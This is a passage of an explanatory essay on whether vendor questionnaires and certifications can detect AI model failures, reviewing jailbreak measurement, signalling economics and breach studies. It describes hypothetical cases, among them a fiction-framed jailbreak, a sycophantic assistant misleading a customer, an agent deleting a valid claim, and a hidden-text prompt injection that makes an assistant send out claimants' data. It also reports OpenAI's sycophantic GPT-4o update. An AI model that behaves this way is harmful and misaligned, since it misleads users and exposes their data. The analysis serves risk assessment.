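# Can vendor risk questionnaires detect model-level failures in AI products?

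## What vendor questionnaires are and what AI buyers now ask of them

A vendor risk questionnaire is what a buyer sends a vendor, before or during a contract, to judge the risk of using its product. Banks, hospitals, universities and government departments send them to their software vendors. Most questions are about controls, which are measures that reduce risk, such as two-factor login or a review of new code before release. Because the vendor writes the answers, buyers also collect documents to back them up. An attestation is a formal statement by the vendor or an outside auditor that certain controls exist or work. A certification is an outside body's decision that an organisation or product meets a published standard.

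Vendor questionnaires developed around computer security. Lee (2025), in *Why Security Questionnaires Are a Familiar—but Ineffective—Norm for Assessing Risk*, traces the practice to the late 1990s. It spread after 2005, when Shared Assessments, a membership organisation for people who manage supplier risk, published a standard form. Buyers now also use questionnaires to assess AI products, including customer-service chatbots and agents, which are AI systems that can take actions such as sending messages or spending money. The publishers of the standard forms have added questions about AI, and companies that make or use AI can seek certification under a new international standard.

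### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose an insurance company wants an AI assistant that can answer customers' questions about policies, read the documents they upload, and update claims. A start-up sells one built on an upstream model, which another company made and the start-up rents.

The insurer first ranks the vendor by risk. Someone in procurement or the supplier-risk team notes what the vendor will have access to (personal data, internal systems) and what would stop working if the vendor's service failed. A firm that waters the office plants may get no questionnaire, but the assistant's vendor gets a long one because the assistant will handle claims. Standard questionnaires come in several lengths for this reason. CAIQ, a widely used questionnaire for cloud services, had 261 questions in its 2021 version and 124 in a short version for low-risk purchases (Theimer, 2021, *What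 is CAIQ?*).

Next the insurer sends the questionnaire. At the start-up it will probably go to whoever handles security or compliance, or to a salesperson with a file of earlier answers. ServiceNow's *Using the SIG questionnaire for a risk assessment* (2025), a help page for software that many buyers use, describes two options for the vendor's contact, who can upload a completed spreadsheet or fill in a form inside the buyer's system. Some large vendors write their answers once and give them to every customer. Zoom, for example, offers a ready-made questionnaire that covers its meetings, phone, webinar and chat products. Reusing answers saves time. Lee estimates that each form takes 5 to 15 hours and says that larger companies can receive hundreds a month. But the person answering may know a lot about the company's security and very little about its model, which in the start-up's case nobody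 on staff trained.

The insurer collects certificates and audit reports along with the form. The University of Toronto's *Usage guide*, for example, requires staff to have a completed questionnaire (CAIQ, the rival SIG, or one designed for universities), an ISO 27001 security certificate, an auditor's SOC 2 report if there is one, and the name of someone at the vendor who can answer questions.

An analyst at the insurer then reads the file, scores it and writes back about the gaps. If the start-up has answered "no" to two-factor login for administrators, for example, the analyst will ask when that will change. Buyers may not do this carefully. Lee says that they rarely evaluate the answers properly and often treat a vendor as secure once it returns the form, and cites a figure that 34% of supplier-risk professionals believe what vendors write. Vanta, which first published Lee's article, sells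 software for demonstrating compliance by other means, so it has a reason to criticize questionnaires. Still, Lee's description would surprise few people who have filled one in.

If the answers satisfy the analyst, the two companies sign a contract, which usually requires the start-up to report breaches and keep its certificates current. A year later, the insurer asks for a new audit report and an updated form. By then the start-up may have rewritten the assistant's instructions many times, and the upstream company may have replaced the model. Neither change prompts a new review unless the contract requires one.

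The insurer's staff may have watched a demonstration or run a trial, but the routine does not require anyone to enter a prompt into the assistant and read its response.

### The main documents

Shared Assessments' form is the Standardized Information Gathering (SIG) questionnaire. Its web-based edition, the *SIG EV Questionnaire*, covers 21 areas of a vendor's operations, including access control, physical security, human resources and, now, artificial intelligence. (Zoom's ready-made version covers 18, so it probably follows an older edition.) As Shared Assessments announced in *Coming Soon* (2025), the 2026 edition also refers to ISO 42001, the new standard for AI management. The form mainly records a vendor's own description of its procedures.

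The Consensus Assessment Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ) comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit. The current version, the Alliance's *STAR Level 1* (2026), is a list of yes-or-no questions about which security controls a cloud service has. A vendor can post its completed form in the Alliance's public registry. Theimer warns that people often mistake this self-assessment for certification, which is a separate and higher step. The Alliance also publishes an AI version, the AI-CAIQ, which its *AICM and AI-CAIQ FAQ* (2025) presents as a tool for assessing either one's own AI controls or a vendor's. Both forms record which controls a vendor reports having, and neither involves running the product.

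SOC 2 is an audit framework from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Unlike a questionnaire, which the vendor answers itself, it requires an independent accounting firm to examine a service company's controls and write a report. arc42's *SOC 2*, a reference page for software architects, points out that there is no certificate, so the vendor shows customers the report itself. For a "Type 2" report, the auditor tests whether the controls worked over a period of months, not just whether they existed on one day. A report can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but need not cover all five. ContractPodAI (2025), which sells AI software for managing contracts, has a Type 2 report on security, availability and confidentiality. A customer can learn from it how the company protects contracts from intruders, but none of the three subjects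 covers whether the software summarises a contract correctly.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. According to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), it concerns a management system that covers people, policies and technology. An outside certifier checks that the company runs such a system, so this assessment, too, is of an organisation's procedures. The company's management chooses how much of the business the certificate covers, and may limit it to a single office.

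ISO 42001 applies the same idea to AI. It covers how a company manages its AI systems, though a buyer could easily mistake it for a safety test of the product because its title mentions AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces its wording unchanged. A company must assess, at planned intervals, the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people, and keep the results. It must also monitor and measure, but it decides what to measure and how. One listed control has the company define and document its measures for verifying an AI system and the criteria for using them. The standard sets no pass mark for the system's behaviour, and companies need not adopt every listed control. So two vendors could both hold the certificate even if one spends weeks attacking its own assistant before each release and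 the other runs a short checklist.

The standard does require a company to write down its tests and keep the results, so a buyer who asks for those results, and not just the certificate, may learn a good deal about the product.

### Why buyers worry about their suppliers

The usual argument for vendor questionnaires is based on the share of data breaches that involve a third party. Each year Verizon, the American telecoms company, analyses security incidents contributed by nearly a hundred organisations, including forensic firms, insurers and police forces. Its *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches, 48% of which involved a third party. The share was 30% a year earlier and, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025), 15% the year before that.

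Verizon counts a vendor as "involved" in several kinds of breach, which Munera (2026) sets out in *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. Attackers may get in through a flaw in software the victim bought, steal the victim's data from a vendor that stores it, or break into a vendor and use its connection to reach the victim's own network, as happened to the retailer Target in 2013. Verizon added software flaws to the measure in its 2024 report, and Dark Reading's *Supply Chain Breaches Up 68% Year Over Year, According to DBIR* said at the time that the resulting rise owed as much to the change in counting as to attackers. Alex Pinto, who leads the research at Verizon, defends the change by arguing that choosing a vendor also means choosing its vulnerabilities. That seems reasonable, but it means the 48% is not the share of breaches that vendors caused.

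The figure also does not show that reviewing vendors helps. Gupta points out in a commentary on it that Verizon did not measure which victims had reviewed their suppliers. The breakdown by industry is only weak evidence that reviews help. Third parties were involved in 34% of breaches in finance, where regulators have long expected supplier reviews, and in 61% in manufacturing. But these are shares of each industry's breaches, not rates of being breached, and Verizon cautions that differences between industries can reflect reporting rules and sample size.

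Verizon's breach count has a further limit for AI buyers, because it includes only incidents in which an unauthorised person is confirmed to have accessed data. It leaves out cases where an assistant gives a customer bad advice, however much harm results.

### Failures of the model itself

A model-level failure is harmful or wrong behaviour by the AI model itself, which can occur even when the computer systems around it are secure. Three kinds matter most here, and the insurer's assistant could show any of them.

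A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its rules forbid. Suppose the start-up has instructed the assistant never to explain how to get a false claim past the fraud checks. A user asks for a scene from a novel, with realistic detail, in which a retired claims adjuster teaches a nephew the trade. The assistant writes the scene, and in it the adjuster accurately explains how to get a false claim past the checks.

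Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. For example, a customer writes that she is going to cancel her separate flood insurance because she is sure her home policy covers flooding. The assistant correctly replies that the home policy excludes floods. When she insists that she has read it closely, the assistant apologises and tells her she is right, and she cancels the flood insurance.

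An unsafe agent action is a harmful step taken by an AI system that can act. For example, suppose an employee tells an AI assistant to clear duplicate claims out of the queue. Two neighbours in the same building have reported damage from the same burst pipe, and the assistant mistakes the second claim for a copy of the first and deletes it, along with its photographs. Nobody attacked the system, the employee's order was sensible, and the assistant had permission to delete claims.

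Prompt injection is one route to such an action. It works by hiding instructions in material that a model reads, which the model then follows as if its user had given them. Suppose a customer uploads a repair bill with a line of white text on the white page, instructing the assistant to approve the claim and send the last ten claimants' details to an outside address. No employee sees the line, but the assistant reads it with the rest of the bill and complies. This differs from a jailbreak, where the user is trying to get the model to break its rules, because the attacker is whoever wrote the document and the user may be an employee who only asked for a summary.

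These scenes differ from the failures that security questionnaires were developed around. In an ordinary data breach, a thief logs in with a stolen password and copies the claim files, and the model plays no part. In an ordinary system failure, the start-up's servers crash and the assistant is unavailable for the weekend. During the jailbreak, the bad advice and the deleted claim, the servers ran, the encryption held and every login was genuine. The start-up could have given truthful, satisfactory answers to every question about those controls.

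Security breaches and model failures can overlap. The hidden line in the repair bill exposes personal data to a stranger, which is a breach by Verizon's definition, even though the model's behaviour caused it. Ordinary controls can also limit the harm without improving the model. The hidden instruction can't be completed if the assistant's account is blocked from sending mail outside the company, and the neighbour can get her claim back if deleted claims stay recoverable for thirty days. An insurer may therefore learn something useful from a security form about how bad a failure would be, but not how likely one is.

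### What it means to detect a failure

A questionnaire detects a failure when it flags most of the products that have the failure and clears most of those that don't. Suppose the insurer is considering ten assistants, three of which would readily obey hidden instructions. If all ten vendors tick "yes" beside a question about protection against prompt injection, the form has flagged none of the three. If the analyst distrusts every "yes" and rejects all ten, the insurer avoids the three bad products but also loses the seven good ones, and it could have rejected them all without sending the form. The answers help only to the extent that they differ between the three bad products and the seven good ones.

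Someone also has to decide what counts as failing. That should depend on how often a product misbehaves in the work the buyer has in mind, and how much misbehavior the buyer can tolerate. A failure rate that would be a nuisance in an assistant that drafts newsletters could be unacceptable in one that deletes claims. Failing every product that can ever be jailbroken would be too strict, because a sufficiently patient attacker can probably jailbreak any assistant now on sale.

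None of the documents in the insurer's file measures such a rate directly, but they could still detect failures indirectly. Companies that write careful policies, review changes and submit to audits may also be the ones whose assistants behave well. A form about procedures would then be a clue to behaviour, as buyers have long hoped it is to security. But nearly every vendor, careful or not, may give much the same answers. Buyers therefore need evidence on whether vendors of products that behave well give good answers and hold valid certificates noticeably more often than vendors of products that do not. Where the documents fall short, buyers also need to know whether to test products instead of collecting the paperwork, or to do both.

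## What a vendor's answer can reveal in theory

Suppose the insurer asks the start-up whether two-factor login is switched on for every administrator, and how often jailbreaks succeed against the assistant. An answer can help the insurer tell a failing product from a sound one only if four conditions hold. The vendor must know the truth and have a reason to tell it. Two careful people who looked into the question must reach the same answer. And the answer must stay true until the next review.

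The login question works well because someone at the start-up can check a settings page, and "every administrator" leaves little room for interpretation. The answer also tends to stay accurate, because someone would have to switch the setting off deliberately. The weakness is that the vendor has a motive to lie, since a "no" could lose it the sale. But lying carries some risk, because the insurer can ask for a screenshot or send an auditor.

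The jailbreak question does badly on all four conditions. The start-up may never have measured how often jailbreaks succeed against its assistant, and if it has and the rate is high, it has a strong incentive not to disclose it. The rate also depends on what counts as an attempt and what counts as a success, and a new version of the model can change it overnight.

### States and rates

Two-factor login is either on or off at any moment, no matter who checks. A product's weakness to jailbreaks is the share of attempts that succeed, so someone has to decide which attempts to count before measuring it.

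The number of tries matters because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may comply the next time. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, an older model that anyone can download. Their scoring model found no harmful answers when they sent each request once, but it found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests when they sent each one 100 times.

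If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. A 1% chance per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the figure for 392 tries as 98%. It uses 392 because an earlier study gave one jailbreak method that many tries and its rival only one, then concluded that the first worked better. The start-up could truthfully report 1%, 60% or 98% for the same assistant, depending on how many tries it chose to allow.

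The result of a jailbreak test also depends on which answers count as successes. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and tried them on three models. The success rate was 96.0% when scoring only checked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when it checked whether the answers were specific and convincing. Of the 50 answers the researchers read from one model, 31 merely translated the request back into English.

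The rate also depends on the configuration, meaning the tools, instructions and safeguards around the model. The technology news site VentureBeat reports Anthropic's own figures for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model used a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. An insurer that asked only for "the prompt injection rate of the model" could have received any of these numbers.

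A rate is meaningful only if the tester has first specified the harmful goals, the conditions, the number of tries and how success is judged. Chouldechova and colleagues give roughly this list. A vendor that has never done this work has no rate to report. To answer honestly, it would have to tell the insurer "we don't know", which is hard to write on a form that decides a contract.

Some facts about an AI product are states rather than rates, such as whether the assistant can delete a claim without a person's approval, or the name of the upstream model. A questionnaire can record these about as well as it records login settings.

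### How far an answer should move the buyer

The start-up will find it much easier to answer "Do you test for jailbreaks?" It knows whether it does, and the answer probably won't change before the next review. But nearly every vendor can say yes, so a yes does little to distinguish one vendor from another.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 AI products, 200 fail by the buyer's standard and 800 are sound. The buyer asks every vendor whether it tests for jailbreaks, and 95% of vendors with sound products and 90% of vendors with failing products say yes. The buyer also runs a behavioural test on each product, and 90% of the failing products and 10% of the sound ones fail it.

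| What the buyer learns | Failing products (of 200) | Sound products (of 800) | Chance that such a product fails | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor says yes | 180 | 760 | 19% | 0.95 |
| Vendor says no | 20 | 40 | 33% | 2 |
| Product passes the test | 20 | 720 | 3% | 0.11 |
| Product fails the test | 180 | 80 | 69% | 9 |

Before asking anything, the buyer would put the chance of failure at 20%. A yes from the vendor lowers it only to about 19%. Passing the test lowers it to about 3%, and failing raises it to about 69%.

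The last column gives the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting an answer or test result for a failing product divided by the probability of getting it for a sound one. The ratio is 90% divided by 95%, or about 0.95, for a yes, and 90% divided by 10%, or 9, for a failed test. Multiplying the odds of failure by this ratio gives the new odds. Here the odds start at 1 to 4, and a failed test raises them to 9 to 4, which is the 69% in the table. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so a buyer learns almost nothing from an answer with a ratio near 1, even if the answer is truthful.

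A "no" is more informative. Its ratio is 2, meaning that vendors with failing products are twice as likely as vendors with sound ones to admit they do no testing. But only 60 of the 1,000 vendors say no, so a buyer that turned them all away would avoid 20 of the 200 failing products and lose 40 sound ones.

A long questionnaire could make up for weak questions if each answer were a separate piece of evidence, but answers rarely are. Twenty independent yeses, each with a ratio of 0.95, would lower the chance of failure from 20% to about 8%. In practice, the same person fills in the whole form, and a vendor that is generous to itself on one question will probably be generous on the next. In that case the twentieth yes adds very little to the first.

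A vendor can truthfully say that it tests how its models behave and still miss a failure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had run standard sets of questions and safety checks on the update, asked its own experts to try it, and given it to a small number of users, who liked it. Some of the experts said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* contrasts this with OpenAI's public promise of "rigorous measurement". If a buyer had asked whether OpenAI tested its models' behaviour, the company could have said yes and described a long list of tests, and the buyer would have found the gap only by asking about sycophancy in particular.

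### When vendors have reason to be honest

The vendors in the example have so far told the truth. The economist George Akerlof explained in 1970 why a market may reward them for doing otherwise. He described a used-car market in which sellers know which cars are "lemons" and buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that suits an average car. Owners of good cars find this price too low and leave the market, which lowers the average quality and therefore the price buyers will offer. The same could happen to makers of AI assistants. If the insurer can't tell a carefully tested assistant from a carelessly tested one, it will pay the same for both, and the careful vendor can't recover the cost of its testing.

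In principle, a questionnaire lets careful vendors identify themselves. Economists call this signalling, and it works only if careless vendors find the signal harder or more expensive to send. A careless vendor can write "yes" on a form as easily as a careful one, unless somebody might check the answer.

Insurers that sell cover against cyberattacks face this problem because they set prices partly on what clients report about their own security. *Cyber-Insurance as a Signaling Game* (Laszka, Panaousis and Grossklags, 2018) models it as a two-player game. Only the firm knows its true level of security, and it can report any level it likes. The insurer sees the report and decides whether to pay for an audit, which always reveals the true level. It then names a price, and the firm accepts or declines.

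In the worked example, each firm has a 50%, 65%, 80% or 95% chance of avoiding an attack. Half of the firms are at the two lowest levels, but in equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing its own strategy, no firm reports either level. The insurer never audits a firm that reports 80%. It audits every firm that reports 95% if an audit costs less than 0.22 units, about 4% of the loss from an attack, and audits no firms above that price. As audits get more expensive, more firms claim the top level. By then the insurer charges the same price to firms that report 80% and firms that report 95%, so it no longer treats the difference between the reports as information.

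The numbers come from one hypothetical market, and the model leaves out any penalty for lying, which is an important omission. A firm caught lying in the model only gets the price that suits its true level, so a weak firm has little to lose by exaggerating.

Panda, Woods and colleagues (2019), in *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts*, add a penalty. In their model a firm can claim a discount for security measures, whether or not it has them. The insurer checks only after a breach, and if it finds that the firm lied, it refuses to pay for the loss. Honesty then pays when the discount is worth less than the chance of getting caught multiplied by the loss the firm would have to bear. For a firm that weighs gains and losses equally, the insurer has to audit at least this share of breaches:

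discount ÷ (chance of a breach × loss from a breach)

Panda and colleagues use a premium of $3,630, a 1.5% chance of a breach and a loss of $170,000. With those figures, an insurer that offers a 25% discount must audit after about 36% of breaches to deter lying, and one that offers a 5% discount must audit after about 7%. Fewer audits would be enough for firms that fear a large loss. Occasional audits can therefore keep firms honest if the reward for lying is small and the penalty is large.

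Deterrence can also fail if the insurer doesn't find audits worth paying for. In the model, the insurer stops auditing once the share of firms that really have the security measures passes 97% if an audit costs $5,000, or 41% if it costs $100,000. At the higher cost, an insurer that believed 60% of its clients were secure would never audit, and every client would claim the discount, whether or not it had the measures.

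In practice, insurers seem to check little. Panda and colleagues interviewed nine British underwriters, of whom eight relied on forms that applicants filled in themselves, three used external audits and only one sent auditors to the site. They knew of only one case in which an insurer had refused a claim because the client's security differed from what its application described. They infer that most insurers never audit, but acknowledge that companies may settle such disputes privately.

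A vendor is less likely to be caught by accident in a false answer about its model's behaviour than in one about its security. A breach can prompt an investigation, but a customer who cancels her flood insurance after a sycophantic answer from her insurer's assistant may never find out that it misled her. However, the insurer can check the assistant's behaviour without visiting the vendor's offices or reading its records. It needs only access to the product and someone to write the prompts. If that costs much less than a security audit, more buyers can afford to check, and vendors have more reason to answer honestly.

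Penalties are also harder to get right when the vendor may not know the truth. *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) studies laws that require firms to report breaches. An auditor who finds an unreported breach cannot tell whether the firm hid it or never noticed it, which makes it hard to set the right penalty. An insurer would face the same problem if a start-up wrote "we are not aware of any successful jailbreaks" about an assistant that the insurer then jailbroke in ten minutes. If buyers punish only deliberate lies, the start-up is safest not testing for jailbreaks. Punishing every wrong answer also penalizes honest vendors, though Laube and Böhme point out that strict penalties give firms a reason to look harder for what they might otherwise miss.

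### Models that vendors rent and models that change

Vendors' ignorance is a bigger problem for AI products than for most software because so many vendors build on another company's model. These vendors can describe their own code and staff, but they know much less about how the upstream company trained the model and what it tested. Some may not even have a full list of the models they depend on. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites earlier research in which such dependencies were often implicit and poorly tracked.

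The start-up can pass on the upstream company's published test results, which are often far more detailed than anything it could produce itself, but those results may describe a different configuration. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company's own account of its tests, reports that the model handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website than through the programming interface without a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message). The website's system prompt includes safety guidance. A start-up that rents the model through the interface writes its own system prompt, so neither result measures its assistant.

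The upstream company may also change which model answers. Safeguards on Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, diverted some requests to the older Opus 4.8, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. A tester therefore measures a mixture of models unless they bypass the safeguards, in which case they measure something the public can't use. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) makes the related argument that evaluators tend to examine either the upstream model or the finished application, and overlook the other components and how they interact. In the insurer's case, those components might include the software that extracts text from repair bills, which determines whether the hidden white line reaches the model.

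A vendor's answers can also go out of date when the model is updated. OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o in about a year. A buyer that reviewed its vendors annually would have spent most of the year relying on answers about a version that no longer existed. OpenAI began releasing the sycophantic update on a Thursday and started to withdraw it the following Monday. The company had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

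Ordinary software also changes between reviews, but an update to the claims system normally leaves the login settings alone unless somebody means to change them. An update to a model can change its behaviour in ways nobody intended. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, may have produced the sycophancy together. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) makes the more general point that the usual ways of tracking software, such as version numbers that indicate how much has changed, do not carry over to AI systems.

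A buyer also cannot assume that a newer model is safer. The Decoder reported that attackers given 15 attempts on one prompt injection benchmark succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against its successor, Opus 5. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* also identifies a decline in how Mythos 5 handled the risk of self-harm, which Anthropic had disclosed quietly under a reassuring headline. A vendor's answer that was accurate before a model update may therefore overstate or understate the risk afterwards.

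A vendor can narrow this gap by staying on a fixed version of the upstream model, where the upstream company allows it, and by promising to tell customers before it switches. A questionnaire can usefully ask about both because they are standing arrangements.

### Asking for a measured result

Much of this criticism applies to badly written questions, and the insurer could write a better one. It might ask the start-up to test the version now on sale, with the instructions and tools the insurer's customers will get, on 200 harmful requests of specified kinds, with 20 attempts at each. The start-up would report how many requests succeeded, who judged the answers, and the date of the test. Nguyen and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers define success explicitly, give each attack the same number of tries, check that the scorer is accurate, and report how failures add up over repeated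 attempts.

A question like this fixes most of the problems with "How often does the assistant give in?" It has a definite answer, and the start-up has to find out the truth before it can reply. A vendor that replies "we have no such result" has still told the insurer something useful. The answer can still go out of date, but the insurer can use the date and version to tell when it has.

The rewritten question in effect asks the vendor to run a behavioural test and report the results on the form. The answer's likelihood ratio could come close to the test's own if the vendor runs the test properly and reports it in full. But vendors may leave out embarrassing results, and even an honestly reported test covers only a sample of what users will try. The insurer also has to give every vendor the same test specification. Otherwise it may prefer a vendor that reports a 2% failure rate after one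 attempt per request to a safer one that reports 10% after twenty.

A written answer also helps because a false statement can have legal consequences. Panda and colleagues found a case in which an insurer refused to pay on a cyber policy after the client had wrongly stated on its application that its security patches were in place. Insurance applicants have an unusually strict duty of good faith, so the parallel with software vendors is imperfect. But a buyer can make the vendor's answers part of the contract and claim damages if they prove false.

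The legal risk that deters a vendor from giving a false answer depends on the answer's wording. One afternoon of testing makes "we test for jailbreaks" true, so a vendor takes almost no legal risk by writing it. If the start-up writes that 4 of 200 jailbreak attempts succeeded against a named version on a given date, the insurer's lawyers can ask for the test records.

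## Statistical studies: did security questionnaires and certificates predict breaches?

Security questions come much closer to meeting the four conditions for a useful answer than questions about a model's behaviour do, so if questionnaires and certificates predict failures anywhere, they should predict them in security. Researchers, insurance brokers and the British government have studied whether the controls organisations reported, or the certificates they held, were linked to the attacks they suffered.

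### Firms with more controls reported more attacks

In 2020 and 2021, Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics sent a compulsory security survey to 2,500 private firms with more than ten employees, and 2,020 replied. The firms answered yes or no to questions about 20 security controls and reported whether they had had to handle a cyber attack in the past 12 months. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues analysed the 993 firms that knew about the government's security guidance. These firms had 15 of the controls on average, and 46% had handled an attack.

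The firms with more controls reported more attacks, the opposite of what a buyer would expect. Each additional control was associated with a 2.3 percentage point higher chance of an incident, even after the researchers adjusted for size, industry and internet use. Firms with all six basic controls were 9.5 percentage points more likely to report an incident than firms that lacked at least one. Those controls were: a strong password policy, prompt updates, two-factor login, malware detection, software that its maker still supports, and encryption.

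Gandal and colleagues explain that firms often add controls after an attack, and that attractive targets have more reason to add them. The British government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), which interviews the same organisations more than once, supports the first point. Among organisations that had suffered a harmful incident by the first interview, the rate of gaining a full set of five basic controls by the second was 2.5 times the rate of losing it. Among organisations with no incident, the two rates were almost equal. Part of the Israeli result may also arise because the Israeli survey counted failed attempts as incidents, and a firm with good monitoring is more likely to notice those.

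To separate cause from effect, the researchers needed an instrumental variable, in this case something that had led some firms to add controls early whether or not they had been attacked. They used the government's guidance, published in June 2017, well before the year the survey asked about. Of the 993 firms, 384 said they had followed it in full.

Suppose 100 firms follow the guidance and 100 similar firms do not. According to the study's estimates, about 15 more firms in the first group will have all six basic controls, and about 6 fewer will report an incident. If the extra controls are the only reason for the difference in incidents, they prevent an incident in 6 of those 15 firms. On that assumption, the unrounded figures imply that having all six controls lowers a firm's chance of an incident by 38 percentage points. For the riskiest firms, which are large, high-revenue firms that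 sell online and use cloud services, the estimated chance falls from 80% to 42%.

The estimate's margin of error runs from a reduction of about 80 points to a slight increase, so the study gives reasonable but not strong evidence that the controls work. The estimate may overstate their effect if firms that followed the guidance also differed in other ways, such as training their staff better or setting up the same controls more carefully. Gandal and colleagues point out that some firms may have followed the guidance because of an attack, which would make the controls look less effective than they are. Only about a tenth of the firms that handled an incident reported any harm from it.

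The unadjusted figures show what a buyer would face.

| Share of firms that handled an attack | Followed the guidance in full | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Had all six basic controls | 47% | 65% |
| Lacked at least one | 38% | 41% |

In both columns, the firms that reported having all six controls had the higher rate. People who take blood-pressure pills have more heart attacks than people who don't, even though the pills prevent heart attacks. Someone who avoids the pills for that reason and a buyer who favours vendors with more controls both confuse what prevents harm with what predicts it. In the top row, the rates also differ by 18 points between firms that gave identical answers about the six controls. Gandal and colleagues attribute this gap to timing, since many firms that hadn't followed the guidance probably added their controls after an attack.

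These firms had little reason to lie to the state's statisticians, and only 39% claimed to have followed the guidance in full, which suggests that most were candid. But the survey covered past attacks, and buyers care about future ones. A firm that added controls after a bad year may be safer than average from then on. Gandal and colleagues cite two studies of American hospitals that are consistent with this. Angst and colleagues (2017) found more breaches at hospitals that invested more in security, while Kwon and Johnson (2014) found that hospitals that invested before any breach were less likely to have one later. A buyer might therefore learn more by asking when and why a vendor adopted a control than by asking whether it has one.

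### Insurance claims

Insurance claims measure harm better than the Israeli survey's incidents do, because a firm normally claims only after a loss. Brokers can match claims with the security forms their clients fill in. In 2023 the American broker Marsh McLennan published the results of one such comparison, which used a self-assessment questionnaire with hundreds of questions.

The strongest predictor was hardening, which means applying secure settings to servers and other systems and enforcing them automatically. Organisations that did this were 5.58 times less likely to have an incident than those that did not. The figure was 2.92 for tight control of administrators' rights, 2.23 for endpoint detection software, which watches each computer for signs of an attack, and 2.19 for fixing serious software flaws within seven days. It was only about 1.4 for two-factor login, which insurers favour.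 Marsh found that two-factor login helped only when it covered all sensitive data, all remote logins and all administrator accounts. A firm that used it on half its accounts could truthfully answer yes to a loosely worded question but get little protection.

These numbers look much better for questionnaires than the Israeli ones, but they probably overstate how well questionnaires predict breaches. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, a review of research on security controls, point out that Marsh tested each control separately. An organisation that hardens its servers probably does many other things well, so the 5.58 may partly measure general competence. Marsh also tested hundreds of answers, and the largest result from that many tests tends to be partly due to luck. Finally, Marsh sells insurance and security advice, so it benefits when clients believe its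 questionnaire identifies the controls worth paying for.

Marsh highlighted smaller differences two years later. Its *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that organisations that regularly rehearse their response to a breach are 13% less likely to have a serious incident. If 100 in every 1,000 organisations without rehearsals had a serious incident, 87 in every 1,000 with rehearsals would. A buyer could not choose between two vendors on that basis. Phishing-resistant two-factor login was associated with a 9% lower breach risk than other kinds.

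A vendor that says yes to using endpoint software may not say how many of its computers run it. In the 2025 figures, each rise of 25 percentage points in that share went with a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach. Two vendors could both answer yes, one with the software on half its computers and the other with it on all of them, and the second would have roughly a fifth less risk. A yes has also become less informative because almost everyone can give it. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that the share of organisations with endpoint software rose from 82% to 91% in two years, and that the share with a target time for fixing critical flaws rose from 53% to 89%. Having a target is also easier than meeting it. In 2023 only 24% of organisations told Marsh that they fixed high-severity flaws within a week.

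Aon, another large broker, found that the link between answers and claims depends on client size. Aon's *Tackling Ransomware* (2025) compares claims with "red flags", meaning critical controls that clients reported lacking, between mid-2021 and mid-2024. Red flags became rarer among both smaller and larger companies. The frequency of ransomware claims fell by 40% among companies with revenue below $1 billion, but ransomware claims rose among larger companies.

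Aon offers several explanations. Attackers often tailor their methods to a large target, so common controls may matter less. Large companies also started with fewer red flags, which left less room for improvement. And a large company's answers are less likely to describe its whole network. This last problem also matters for questionnaires sent to big software vendors, where the person answering may know one division well and guess about the rest.

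Aon's evidence is weaker than Marsh's because it compares whole groups of clients over time. It can't show whether the companies with missing controls were the ones that made claims, and Aon acknowledges that following individual companies would have been better. Ransomware claims could have fallen among smaller companies for reasons unrelated to their answers. Aon also found that clients missing one or two essential controls were likely to be missing others, which confirms that the answers on a long form are not independent.

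### Certificates and the firms that seek them

Cyber Essentials is a British government-backed certificate, launched in 2014, that covers five basic areas: firewalls, secure settings, user access, malware protection and software updates. For the ordinary certificate, an organisation completes a self-assessment, a senior person signs it, and an outside body reviews it. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems.

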